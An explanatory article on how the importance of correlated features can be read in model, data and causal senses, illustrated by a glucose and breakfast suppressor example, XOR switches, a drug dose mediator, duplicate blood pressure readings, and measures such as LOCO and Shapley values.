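# What it means for a feature to matter when inputs are correlated: redundancy, denoising, and predictive versus causal readings

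## The question and the concepts it needs

Feature importance is the study of what each input contributes to a prediction. A predictive model estimates something hard to observe, such as whether a patient has a disease, from easier measurements, such as a blood test and the answers to a few questions. If the inputs are unrelated and the model adds them up with weights, an input helps only when it carries information of its own about what is being predicted. When inputs are correlated, one may largely repeat another, or may be useless alone but improve the prediction by correcting another. Statisticians, psychometricians, neuroimaging researchers and developers of explanation tools for machine learning have all encountered these effects, often under different names. The effects matter in practice because people readily assume that an input that helps predict an outcome also causes it, or that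 changing the input would help.

### A blood test after breakfast

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use a case small enough to work out by hand. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to find out whether the patient has diabetes. The doctor had asked the patient to skip breakfast, and the patient ate anyway. In this simplified setting the glucose reading G follows the equation

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

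where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is noise. Each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4 to the reading and diabetes adds 40. Of all patients, 15% have diabetes. Breakfasts average 60 g with a standard deviation of 25 g, and the noise averages zero with a standard deviation of 10. (The paper's notation labels 25 and 10 as variances, but its own derivation squares the 10, which only makes sense for a standard deviation.) Breakfast and diabetes are independent: patients with the disease eat neither more nor less than the others.

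Suppose the reading is 140 and the patient ate 60 g. Without diabetes, the expected reading would be 85 + 24 = 109, so 140 is 31 points above it, or 3.1 standard deviations of the noise. With diabetes, the expected reading would be 149, so 140 is 0.9 standard deviations below it. If the noise is normal, a reading of 140 is exp((3.1² − 0.9²)/2) = exp(4.4) ≈ 81 times as likely from a patient with diabetes as from one without. The odds before the test were 15 to 85, or 0.176. Multiplying by 81 gives odds of about 14.4 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

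The same calculation for other breakfasts gives very different answers, although the glucose reading is 140 in every row.

| Breakfast | Expected reading without diabetes | Expected reading with diabetes | Probability of diabetes at a reading of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 g | 99 | 139 | 99.9% |
| 60 g | 109 | 149 | 94% |
| 85 g | 119 | 159 | 21% |
| unknown | 109 | 149 | 61% |

In the last row, the expected readings match those for 60 g, but the actual readings vary more widely around them. Differences in breakfast contribute a standard deviation of 0.4 × 25 = 10 points, and noise contributes another 10. Because the variances add, the total standard deviation is √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 points. A reading of 140 is then less surprising in a healthy patient, who may just have eaten a lot.

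All four probabilities come from Bayes' rule, and for a known breakfast the rule reduces to a single formula:

P(Y = 1 | G, C) = σ(0.4 × (G − 0.4C − 109.3))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The formula uses the two measurements only through G − 0.4C, the glucose reading minus breakfast's contribution.

So the size of the breakfast can move the probability of diabetes from near certainty to about one in five. Breakfast size alone carries no information about diabetes, since 15% of patients have it whether they ate 35 g or 85 g. It matters because it accounts for part of the glucose reading. After a large breakfast, the meal can explain a high reading without diabetes, which Martin and Haufe describe as an "explain away effect". Adjusting for breakfast size improves accuracy. If one patient with diabetes and one without are picked at random, the patient with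 diabetes has the higher glucose reading 97.7% of the time, and the higher value of G − 0.4C 99.8% of the time.

### Features, targets and two kinds of association

A feature is one of the measured quantities from which a model predicts. In this case the features are glucose and breakfast. The target is the quantity in the world that the model is meant to predict, which here is whether the patient has diabetes. The model output is the number that the computation returns, such as 94%. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for target and output. The distinction matters because a typing error in the patient's file changes the output but not whether the patient has diabetes. In general statements, Y stands for the target and X1 and X2 for the features; in this example, X1 is glucose and X2 is breakfast. Unless otherwise specified, "the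 model" is a program that has learned the formula above exactly.

A feature has a marginal association with the target if a doctor can learn something about the target from that feature alone. Breakfast has no marginal association with diabetes, but glucose does, because a reading of 140 raises the probability of diabetes from 15% to 61%.

A feature has a conditional association with the target if it still helps the doctor predict the target once the doctor knows the other features. Breakfast has a strong one, because at a glucose reading of 140 the probability drops from 94% to 21% as the meal increases from 60 g to 85 g. Glucose has one too. A photocopy of the lab report would show the opposite pattern to breakfast, because it is informative alone but adds nothing if the doctor already has the original.

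Both kinds of association describe how the quantities vary together across patients, and neither depends on a model. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines them formally, alongside several other senses of relevance. The question "is breakfast associated with diabetes?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies what else the doctor knows.

### Causal graphs, colliders and do(X)

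Associations leave out what influences what. A causal graph supplies this: it is a drawing with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly influences the second. The graph for the breakfast case is

breakfast → glucose ← diabetes

with no arrow between breakfast and diabetes. "Directly" is relative to the variables in the drawing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. Breakfast acts on blood glucose through digestion, and a graph that included digestion would have a chain of arrows where this one has a single arrow.

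Glucose is a collider in this graph, meaning a variable that two others both influence. Knowing a collider's value makes its two causes informative about each other, even if they were independent before. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* (2018) gives the example of ear and throat infections. Even if the two occur independently in the population, they are dependent among people who attend an ear, nose and throat clinic, because a visitor without an ear infection probably came for another reason, which makes a throat infection more likely. Similarly, when something has raised glucose to 140, the less breakfast contributed, the more likely it is that diabetes did.

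Unlike associations, the graph also lets us work out what happens when someone intervenes to set a variable. The notation do(X = x) means setting X to the value x from outside, regardless of what its usual causes would have made it. An intervention replaces the equation for that variable and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, it deletes the arrows that point into the variable.

Suppose a doctor uses a drip to force every patient's glucose to 140. The equation for G becomes simply G = 140, and diabetes no longer has any part in producing the reading. A reading of 140 is then worthless as evidence, and the probability of diabetes is 15%, as it was before the test:

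P(Y = 1 | G = 140) = 61%, but P(Y = 1 | do(G = 140)) = 15%

Observing breakfast and setting it give the same results because no arrow points into breakfast. Patients who happen to eat 85 g and patients told by a researcher to eat 85 g have the same average glucose (125, compared with 115 for a 60 g breakfast) and the same 15% rate of diabetes.

Haufe and Martin's example is artificial, but its graph structure is not unusual. Haufe and colleagues describe a case in which age plays the role of breakfast. A disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need a patient's age to determine whether a given blood pressure is high.

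### Two ways to change the breakfast

For the earlier patient, who had a glucose reading of 140 and a 60 g breakfast, the model returns 94%. The question "What happens if breakfast goes up by 25 g?" can mean two things.

A clerk may replace 60 with 85 in the patient's file and leave the glucose field at 140. The model then computes 140 − 0.4 × 85 = 106 instead of 140 − 0.4 × 60 = 116, and its output falls from 94% to 21%. This is a change to the model's input, in which one number differs and the others stay the same.

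Or someone may give the patient 25 g more carbohydrate at breakfast, before the blood test. This changes the world variable, and whatever breakfast influences changes with it. The extra food raises glucose by 10 points, so the file now records a glucose reading of 150 and a breakfast of 85 g. Since 150 − 34 is again 116, the two changes cancel and the output stays at 94%.

The clerk's change moved the output by 73 percentage points, and the cook's change did not move it. Neither change affects the target, which is whether the patient has diabetes.

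Changing glucose can go wrong in a different way. If an insulin injection brought the reading down from 140 to 100 after the same 60 g breakfast, the output would fall to about two in a million. The injection would change both the world variable and the output, but it would not cure any disease the patient already had.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate the two changes by giving each feature two variables, one for the true property of the object and one for the number plugged into the algorithm. The two normally agree, and they still do after the cook's change, but the clerk sets one feature's number regardless of its true property. They point out that an algorithm's inputs always cause its output, so nobody needs to know the causal relations in the world outside the computer to work out the effect of typing in a different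 number. Because Y stands for the algorithm's output in their paper, E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] refers to the clerk's kind of change, whereas in a medical paper the same expression would be about treating patients.

*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms "model intervention" and "do-intervention" for the two changes. In its example, a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales returns a higher number when somebody enters higher sales, though ice cream sales don't cause drownings. The mismatch has a different cause from the one in the breakfast case. Hot weather raises both sales and swimming, so ice cream sales do have a marginal association with drownings, and adding temperature as a second feature could remove their influence on the output. In the breakfast case, adding glucose as a second feature is what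 gives breakfast its influence. Adding features therefore doesn't always prevent a misleading response to a changed input.

The distinction matters whenever people act on a model's output. Haufe and colleagues discuss banks that predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, and explanation tools that then recommend changes to a rejected applicant, such as a higher salary. A higher salary may improve the chance of repayment as well as the score, as people typically assume of such changes. But changing a feature that, like breakfast, predicts the outcome without affecting it would not improve the chance of repayment, and people cannot tell from the score alone which features are of this kind.

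### Claims about the model, the data and the world

A loose sentence such as "a larger breakfast counts against diabetes" can express at least three different claims.

As a claim about the model, it means that the output falls when the breakfast field increases and the glucose field stays the same. Anyone who can run the model can check this. As a claim about the data, or more exactly about the population they sample, it means that among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate more have diabetes less often. Checking this requires data from patients but doesn't require the model. As a claim about the world, it means that eating a larger breakfast makes diabetes less likely. In this example, the first two claims are true and the third is false.

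The claim about the data can also hold when the claim about the model does not apply. Suppose a clinic never records breakfast and builds a model from glucose alone. The model returns 61% for every patient with a reading of 140, which is right on average because 61% of those patients have diabetes. The claim about the data is still true at this clinic, but the claim about the model does not apply because there is no breakfast field to change.

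Which claim matters depends on who is asking. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a rejected loan applicant with a cancer biologist. The applicant wants to know what would change the decision of the bank's model, while the biologist wants to know which genes determine how a leukaemia responds to a drug. Many models would fit the biologist's measurements equally well, so the biologist does not care about any one of them.

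The contrast is useful, but "true to the data" covers two of the three claims. The biologist wants to find a mechanism, and an association in the data is only evidence for one. This distinction mattered less in Chen and colleagues' test because they simulated the drug response from 40 genes picked at random out of 1,000, so the genes influenced the response and not the reverse. In the breakfast example, the target influences a feature, so an accurate description of the data gives breakfast a role that it does not have in causing diabetes.

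Data can sometimes narrow down the possible graphs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what a statistician could infer from the exact probabilities of three variables. Suppose two of them are independent of each other but become dependent given the third, and each is associated with the third whether or not the other is given. Then the only graph that fits has an arrow from each of the two to the third, like the arrows that meet at glucose. If two variables are instead associated but independent given the third, the third may be a link in a chain that runs in either direction, or a common cause of both. The pattern of dependence is the same in each of these cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

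Even the favourable result for colliders assumes that no independence in the data arises because two influences happen to cancel, and that no hidden variable influences two of the three variables. Suppose the second assumption failed because, contrary to physiology, carbohydrates had no effect on blood glucose, while stress before the appointment both made people eat more and separately raised their glucose. With suitable numbers, this clinic's records would match the original clinic's exactly, and a model fitted to them would have the same formula. But a breakfast with 25 g more carbohydrate would no longer raise the glucose reading, so the two changes in the model's inputs would no longer cancel, and the output for a patient with a reading of 140 would drop from 94% to 21%.

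## Five senses in which a feature can matter

A claim about the model, the data or the world still needs a definition of mattering. Raskutti and colleagues collect five definitions and state each one by what it means for a feature not to matter, much as a null hypothesis describes the absence of an effect. This makes the definitions easier to compare, because a loss of accuracy and a difference in disease rates have different units but either can be zero.

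All five definitions are for the whole population, so they don't involve sampling error. In the formulas below, Xj is the feature in question and X−j is the set of all other features.

### What it means for a feature not to matter

In the functional sense, a feature does not matter if the prediction function ignores it:

f(x) = g(x−j) for every input x

In words, some function g of the other features always gives the same output as f, so changing Xj never changes the output. The definition doesn't involve the target or how often any input occurs. Raskutti and colleagues add local versions, in which the output only has to stay the same near one input. Suppose a clinic shows a warning when the diabetes model's output is above 50%. For a patient with a glucose reading of 140, the warning stays on until the breakfast entry passes about 77 g. Breakfast therefore doesn't matter to the warning near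 60 g, though it does matter globally.

In the marginal sense, a feature does not matter if it has no marginal association with the target:

I(Xj; Y) = 0

I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Correlation is a weaker test because it only measures linear association. If X is normal with mean zero and Y = X², the correlation is zero even though X completely determines Y.

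The conditional sense asks the same question of someone who already knows the other features:

I(Xj; Y | X−j) = 0

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who has several biomarkers available for a disease and wants to know whether measuring a particular one is necessary for the best possible prediction.

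In the risk-based sense, a feature does not matter if the best achievable error is no higher without it:

min E[L(Y, g(X−j))] = min E[L(Y, f(X))]

L is the loss, a penalty for each prediction given the true outcome, and E is the average over the population. The f on the right ranges over a chosen class of models, such as all linear ones, and the g on the left ranges over the models in that class that don't use Xj. The formula compares the best model of each kind, which differs from deleting a feature from a finished model and measuring how much worse it predicts.

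In the causal sense, a feature does not matter if setting it leaves the target's distribution alone:

P(Y | do(Xj = x)) = P(Y | do(Xj = x′)) for all values x and x′

Glucose matters for diabetes in every sense except this one, since 15% of patients have diabetes whatever reading a doctor forces on them.

The functional definition is a claim about the model, the marginal and conditional definitions are claims about the data, and the causal definition is a claim about the world. The risk-based definition is mostly about the data, but it also depends on the analyst's choice of loss and model class. (With a protected attribute such as sex in place of Xj, Raskutti and colleagues recover several criteria of algorithmic fairness from the same scheme.)

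### When two senses give the same answer

Analysts often have evidence only that a feature matters in one sense, when they want to know whether it matters in another. Raskutti and colleagues prove four lemmas about when it is safe to infer the second from the first.

Lemma 1 links the functional and conditional senses when the features determine the target exactly, Y = f(X), and no feature is determined by the others. With the other features held fixed, knowing Xj helps predict Y if and only if f varies with Xj. The lemma also requires f to be reasonably smooth and Xj to take values throughout its range, because otherwise f could depend on Xj only at values that no patient has.

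Duplicates show why the lemma excludes redundancy. Let X2 be an exact copy of X1, and let f = ½X1 + ½X2. The function depends on both inputs. For example, f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 1, though the input (2, 0) never occurs in the data. Yet neither input matters in the conditional sense, because each adds no information once the other is known.

The target has to be exactly determined because a prediction function usually returns an average, and a feature can affect the target's spread without affecting its average. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) repeats an example from Ewald and colleagues in which Y is normal with mean X1 and variance X2. The function that returns the average does not depend on X2, even though X2 determines how widely Y varies around that average.

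However, this requirement is stronger than necessary. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the two senses also agree if Y is a function of the features plus noise independent of them. For a yes-or-no target, it is enough that the probability of "yes" is a one-to-one transformation of the function's value. The diabetes formula has this form, so breakfast matters in both senses, even though glucose and breakfast together don't determine whether a patient has diabetes.

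Lemma 2 links the risk-based and conditional senses, but it requires a rich model class and a suitable loss. Suppose X1 is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and X2 and Y both equal X1². X2 adds no information to X1, but it still matters in the risk-based sense if the analyst only allows linear models, because a linear model cannot compute X1² from X1. A linear model with X2 predicts Y perfectly, while the best one without it predicts the average, 1/3, every time and has a mean squared error of 4/45, or about 0.09.

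The choice of loss matters because some losses don't measure everything a feature contributes. Suppose a group of patients has a 75% chance of an illness, and a further test splits the group into two equal halves with chances of 60% and 90%. If the loss is the share of wrong diagnoses, the test doesn't help, because the best guess is "ill" in both halves and is wrong for 25% of patients with or without the test. If the loss is instead −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome (log loss, or cross-entropy), the test lowers the average from 0.81 to 0.72 bits. Log loss is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise its average, so any feature that changes those probabilities lowers the minimum. When the models may take any form, the reduction in log loss is exactly the conditional mutual information.

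One direction of the lemma requires weaker assumptions than the other. Dai, Shen and Pan (2021), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, show that if the models may take any form, a feature without conditional association cannot lower the best achievable loss, whichever loss is used. An analyst who finds that accuracy really depends on a feature can therefore conclude that the feature has a conditional association, but finding no change in accuracy supports a much weaker conclusion unless the loss was proper.

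Lemma 3 links the marginal and causal senses when someone has randomised the feature. Write Yˣ for the outcome that a person would have if someone set Xj to x. Then

P(Y | Xj = x) = P(Yˣ | Xj = x) = P(Yˣ) = P(Y | do(Xj = x))

The first equality, called consistency, holds because a person who has the value x shows the outcome that goes with x. The second comes from randomisation. If a coin decides who gets x, the people who get it would respond no differently from everyone else. The last equality is only a change of notation. The lemma also requires the experiment to assign the values in question, since a trial of breakfasts between 20 and 100 g gives no evidence about a breakfast of 300 g.

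*Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Hernán and Robins, uses an invented family of 20 Greek gods to show what can happen without randomisation. Ten of them would die if all 20 had a heart transplant, and ten would die if none did, so transplants make no difference to the death rate. But of the 13 who had a transplant, 7 died (54%), compared with 3 of the other 7 (43%). This gap could arise if sicker gods were more likely to get a transplant.

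Lemma 3 does not cover conditional association. Even if a researcher assigned breakfasts at random, a model that also received the post-meal glucose reading would still rely heavily on breakfast.

Lemma 4 links the conditional and marginal senses, but only in one direction. If a feature is independent of the other features and has no conditional association with the target, it has no marginal association either. This is because a feature without conditional association can only be informative through what it reveals about the other features, and an independent feature reveals nothing about them. Without independence, the implication can fail. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, Y = X1 and X2 is X1 plus a little noise, so X2 predicts Y well on its own but adds nothing once X1 is known.

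### Two switches and one light

The converse of Lemma 4 is false. The standard counterexample is exclusive-or (XOR), which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A staircase light with a switch at each end works this way. Let X1 and X2 be the positions of the downstairs and upstairs switches, 0 for down and 1 for up, and let the light Y be on when they differ. Suppose that across many houses, each switch is up half the time, independently of the other.

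Someone who sees only the downstairs switch learns nothing about the light:

P(Y = 1 | X1 = 0) = P(Y = 1 | X1 = 1) = ½

Someone who knows that the upstairs switch is up can tell from the downstairs switch whether the light is on, because it is on if X1 = 0 and off if X1 = 1. X1 has 0 bits of marginal mutual information with the light and 1 bit of conditional mutual information given the upstairs switch, the most that a yes-or-no target allows. Dropping X1 raises the best achievable error rate from 0% to 50%. The downstairs switch therefore matters in the functional, conditional and risk-based senses but not in the marginal one.

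The causal sense is more awkward. If someone puts every downstairs switch up, half the lights will be on, and the same is true if they put every switch down. By the definition above, the switch therefore has no causal importance. Lemma 3 gives the same result, because the switch positions are as good as randomised and have no marginal association with the light. But in the key to their simulations, Raskutti and colleagues list the inputs of such functions as causally relevant, which contradicts their own definition.

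Their listing is closer to common sense, because flipping the switch changes the light in every house. The definition does not capture this because it compares whole populations, in which the lights that go on balance those that go off. The same happens in the family of gods. A transplant would kill six gods who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die, so it affects 12 of the 20 without changing the death rate. Hernán and Robins distinguish the absence of an average effect from the "sharp" null hypothesis, that nobody is affected. The staircase switch has no average effect, but it violates the sharp null hypothesis.

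Individual effects are usually hard to establish because nobody can observe the same individual both with and without a transplant. They are easier to establish for the light switches. If an experimenter sets the downstairs switch at random and records the position of the upstairs one, then among houses with the upstairs switch up, every light is on when the downstairs switch is in one position and off when it is in the other.

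The perfect balance is fragile. If the upstairs switch were up in 60% of houses, the light would be on in 60% of houses with the downstairs switch down and 40% of those with it up. The downstairs switch would then matter in the marginal sense and in the causal sense as defined. Many methods for inferring causal graphs from data assume that no such exact balancing occurs, an assumption known as faithfulness. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) describes XOR as probably the best-known violation and suggests that versions with more inputs may be uncommon in nature. But near-balance causes much the same problem. If the upstairs switch were up in 52% of houses, the resulting gap of 4 percentage points would be too small to detect reliably in a survey of 200 houses. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx,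 Gretton and Mooij, 2020) cites earlier work that found apparent violations surprisingly often in finite samples.

An analyst who screens features one at a time will discard both switches. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, tested a larger version of the problem with ten features. The target depended on whether an odd number of the first five were 1, and the other five were random. The decision-tree program ID3, trained on 100 examples, was wrong half the time, no better than chance. When the researchers started with all ten features and removed them one by one, keeping the removals that helped, the error fell to zero. Starting with none and adding one at a time brought no comparable gain, as expected when each relevant feature is useless without the other four.

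### A dose and a blood level

A feature that causes the outcome through a measured intermediate step matters in the marginal and causal senses but not in the others. Raskutti and colleagues use the chain X → M → Y with M = X and Y = M. Because M exactly duplicates X, their example mixes the effect of duplication with that of an intermediate step, and adding some noise helps separate the two.

Let X be the dose of a drug, M its level in the patient's blood, and Y the resulting fall in blood pressure, each measured from its average in suitable units:

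M = X + U and Y = M + V

The dose X and the noise terms U and V are independent, each with variance 1. Y then has variance 3, which is the mean squared error of the best prediction made without any information about the patient. Knowing the dose reduces the error to 2, because U and V remain. Knowing the blood level M reduces it to 1, because only V remains. Knowing both also leaves an error of 1, because the best prediction from the two is M, with zero weight on the dose.

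So the dose has a marginal association with the fall in blood pressure but no conditional one. The best function ignores it, and leaving it out does not reduce accuracy. Yet the dose causes the whole effect. Raising every patient's dose by one unit lowers average blood pressure by one unit.

A hospital could save on data entry by no longer recording the dose, but patients would still need the drug. Whether the dose matters also depends on what else the hospital measures. Without a blood test, the dose would be the only feature and would matter in all five senses, even though the drug would work the same way.

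### Four cases side by side

The table shows which of the five senses apply to these two cases, to breakfast in the diabetes example, and to a photocopy of a lab report whose original is also in the file. The entries are for the best possible model of any form, evaluated with log loss.

| Does the feature matter? | Functional | Marginal | Conditional | Risk-based | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
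| Suppressor (breakfast, with glucose) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact duplicate (photocopy, with original) | Depends on the formula | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cause with a measured mediator (dose, with blood level) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| XOR input (one switch, with the other) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not for the population, but yes for each house |

The photocopy's entry is undecided because a model could use the original, the copy or an average of the two and make the same predictions. The photocopy gets a "no" in the conditional sense, but so would the original, because each is dispensable only while the other is present. How to divide credit between them is a separate problem. John and colleagues point out that ordinary data preparation creates the same effect. If a programmer encodes a four-valued colour as four yes-or-no columns, any column can be worked out from the other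 three, so every column is irrelevant in the conditional sense, however informative colour may be.

John and colleagues responded by splitting relevance into two degrees. A feature is strongly relevant if it matters given all the others, and weakly relevant if it matters only given some subset of them. In their example, Y = X1 XOR X2, X4 is always the opposite of X2, and X3 and X5 are always opposites of each other. X1 is strongly relevant. X2 and X4 are weakly relevant because a model needs one of them but not both. X3 and X5 are irrelevant because they have no bearing on Y. Under the marginal sense, none of these features would be relevant, and under the conditional sense, only X1 would be.

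Reyero Lobo and colleagues instead keep the conditional sense as the minimum standard for any importance score, which should be zero exactly when a feature has no conditional association. Before scoring, they exclude features that are exact functions of others. This standard is reasonable for deciding what to measure but poor for deciding what to change, since it would give the drug dose a score of zero.

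Breakfast and the staircase switch differ only in the last column, and only if effects on individuals count. No breakfast gives anyone diabetes or cures it, whereas the switch changes the light in every house. Holding the second input fixed while setting the first also shows the difference. With the upstairs switch held up, moving the downstairs one changes the light, but with glucose held at 140 by a drip, changing breakfast leaves the rate of diabetes at 15%. This test can't replace the causal sense in general, because holding the blood level fixed would make the drug dose appear to have no effect.

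An analyst who knew that the data came from one of these two examples could tell which by checking whether the inputs are correlated. Breakfast and glucose have a correlation of about 0.5, because breakfast partly determines the glucose reading, while the two switches are independent.

The clue does not always work. Suppose Y is one bit of a secret message, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the sender encrypts it by XOR with a random key bit. The model receives the encrypted bit and the key. Like breakfast, the key removes noise from the other input, and changing it does not change the message. Yet the inputs are independent, and all the probabilities are the same as in the staircase example. Marx and colleagues prove that if three variables are pairwise independent but jointly dependent, and no other variables are involved, one of them must be a common effect of the other two, but we cannot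 tell which one from the data.

Dependent inputs can also hide a real effect. Marx and colleagues give the classic example of birth control pills, which raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled exactly, pills would have no marginal association with thrombosis, but they would still be associated with it among women with the same pregnancy status. Data on pills, pregnancy and thrombosis would then show the same pattern of dependence as data on breakfast, glucose and diabetes, even though pills affect thrombosis by two routes and breakfast does not affect diabetes at all.

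## Inputs that repeat each other

Most inputs that repeat each other do so only partially. Suppose a clinic estimates the thickness of a patient's heart wall, Y, from blood pressure in the left arm, X1, and in the right arm, X2. The two readings usually agree closely, but not perfectly. How much each reading adds to a linear prediction of Y depends on three correlations: r1 between X1 and Y, r2 between X2 and Y, and ρ between X1 and X2.

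### Two blood pressure readings

Assume that all three quantities are standardised, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear prediction is then β1X1 + β2X2. Shimono (2026), in *Reading Multiple Regression from an Ellipsoid Inscribed in the Unit Hypercube*, gives the weights for any number of inputs in matrix form. For two inputs, they are

β1 = (r1 − ρr2) / (1 − ρ²) and β2 = (r2 − ρr1) / (1 − ρ²)

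The share of the target's variance that the prediction explains is

R² = (r1² + r2² − 2r1r2ρ) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose each arm's reading has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome (r1 = r2 = 0.6) and the two readings have a correlation of 0.9 with each other (ρ = 0.9). Each weight is then 0.06/0.19 = 0.316, and R² is 0.072/0.19 = 0.379. Either reading alone gives an R² of 0.6² = 0.36, so dropping one lowers R² by only 0.019, while dropping both lowers it by the full 0.379. Of that 0.379, 0.019 is available only from the left arm, 0.019 only from the right, and the remaining 0.341 from either.

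Significance tests can make both readings look unnecessary. *Multiple Linear Regression and Correlation* (O'Neille, 2021) shows that these tests need only the correlations and the sample size. With 100 patients whose data have exactly these correlations, each weight has a t-statistic of 1.72, below the usual threshold of 1.98. A test of both weights together gives F = 29.6, far above the threshold of 3.1. An analyst who removed every input that failed its own test would remove both readings and lose a good model.

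The weight formula also shows when an input is entirely redundant. X2 gets a weight of zero if r2 = ρr1, meaning it is associated with the target only to the extent that it resembles X1. The drug dose was redundant in this way once the model had the blood level. If r2 is below ρr1, the weight is negative. With r1 = 0.6, r2 = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, β2 is −0.21, even though X2 is positively correlated with Y. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses this threshold, taken from Friedman and Wall, to check whether correlation between predictors could explain a reversed sign. The correlation could explain it in only one of the study's conditions. An input with this kind of negative weight both repeats X1 and corrects it. If r2 = 0, it only corrects X1, as the next section explains.

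### Exact copies

If X2 is an exact copy of X1, both formulas become 0/0. Any two weights that add up to 0.6 give the same predictions, whether they are 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 5.6 and −5. The individual weights are not identified: even unlimited data would not determine them, so which pair you get depends on the fitting algorithm.

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ(β1² + β2²) to the mean squared error. For a given total weight, the sum of squares is smallest when the weights are equal, so ridge divides the weight evenly between the two copies. The lasso's penalty is λ(|β1| + |β2|), which is the same however the total is divided, as long as neither weight is negative. A lasso program that starts from zero and updates one weight at a time gives all the weight to the input it updates first. A decision tree uses one input for each split, and exact copies always tie, so the choice depends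 on how the program breaks ties. A random forest considers a random selection of inputs at each split, so over many trees it tends to use both copies about equally.

Near-copies have unique weights, but small accidents of sampling can change them a lot. Suppose ρ = 0.999 and the correlations with the target happen to be 0.600 for X1 and 0.597 for X2. With λ = 0.1 for ridge and lasso, the results are:

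| Method | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | R² in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.80 | −1.20 | 0.36 |
| Ridge | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Lasso | 0.55 | 0 | 0.36 |

In another sample of 100 patients, the order of the two correlations could easily reverse, and the weights would then swap. Someone who reads the lasso's zero as evidence that X2 is irrelevant would then conclude that X1 is irrelevant instead.

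### Leaving one input out

Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) measures how much prediction suffers without an input. The analyst fits one model with all the inputs and another without Xj, and compares their errors:

LOCO(j) = E[(Y − μ−j(X−j))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²]

Here μ is the best prediction from all the inputs, and μ−j is the best prediction without Xj. Raskutti and colleagues therefore classify LOCO as a risk-based measure of importance. For a standardised target, LOCO is the drop in R² when Xj is left out, which is 0.019 for each arm.

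*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) shows that in a linear model, LOCO is βj² times the variance of Xj that the other inputs cannot predict. For each arm, that is 0.316² × 0.19 = 0.019. As the correlation approaches 1, the unpredictable variance goes to zero, and so does LOCO. This result depends on refitting the model, which allows it to use the remaining reading in place of the dropped one. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) shows that scrambling an input without refitting raises the error according to the input's weight, however closely another input duplicates it.

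Whether a low LOCO score is a defect depends on what the score is for. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, consider LOCO appropriate for choosing which features to collect or keep. A clinic that wants to stop measuring one arm can use it to see that it would lose only 0.019. The clinic would need to recalculate the scores before removing anything else, because the remaining arm's LOCO jumps to 0.36. But two scores near zero would mislead a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about the heart.

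No single score can meet both aims, because a score that credits only unique information must give nothing to an exact copy, while one that credits every input carrying the signal must credit inputs the model could lose without predicting any worse. One practical remedy is to score correlated inputs as a group. The two arms together, for example, have the full LOCO of 0.379. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, suggest starting with one input, then repeatedly adding the input most correlated with it and plotting the group's LOCO at each step.

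Shapley values, which average LOCO over smaller models, give each arm (0.36 + 0.019)/2 = 0.189. Verdinelli and Wasserman deny that this solves the problem, and their argument is easiest to see with ten exact copies of variance 1. If Y = 9X1 + noise, X1 does all the work but its Shapley value is only 81/10 = 8.1. If Y = X2 + … + X10 + noise, X1 does none of the work and its Shapley value is again 8.1. (Their formula for the second case gives 100, but there are only 81 units of variance for the ten copies to share.)

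Both equations make Y nine times the common value plus noise, so they produce identical data. This weakens the objection, because no score based only on the data could credit X1 under one equation but not the other. Making that distinction would require knowing how Y is generated.

### Scoring the inputs as if they were unrelated

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose a decorrelated version of LOCO. It keeps the relationship between the target and the inputs, p(y | x, z), but replaces the real population with a hypothetical one in which the input of interest, x, is independent of the other inputs, z. The score is x's LOCO in this hypothetical population. For a standardised input in a linear model, it equals β².

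The decorrelated score is 0.100 for each arm, five times the ordinary LOCO but still far below the 0.36 that either reading explains alone. The score removes the effect of correlation on how replaceable an input is, but it uses the model's weights, which are already split between the two arms.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues question whether importance should always be free of correlation, since the answer depends on what the analyst wants importance to capture. A practical difficulty is that the imaginary population also includes combinations of readings that real patients almost never have. If the readings are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the two arms differ by more than two standard deviations in about 8 patients in a million, compared with 16% of patients if the readings were independent. The score therefore depends heavily on the model's predictions for combinations that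 are almost absent from the data.

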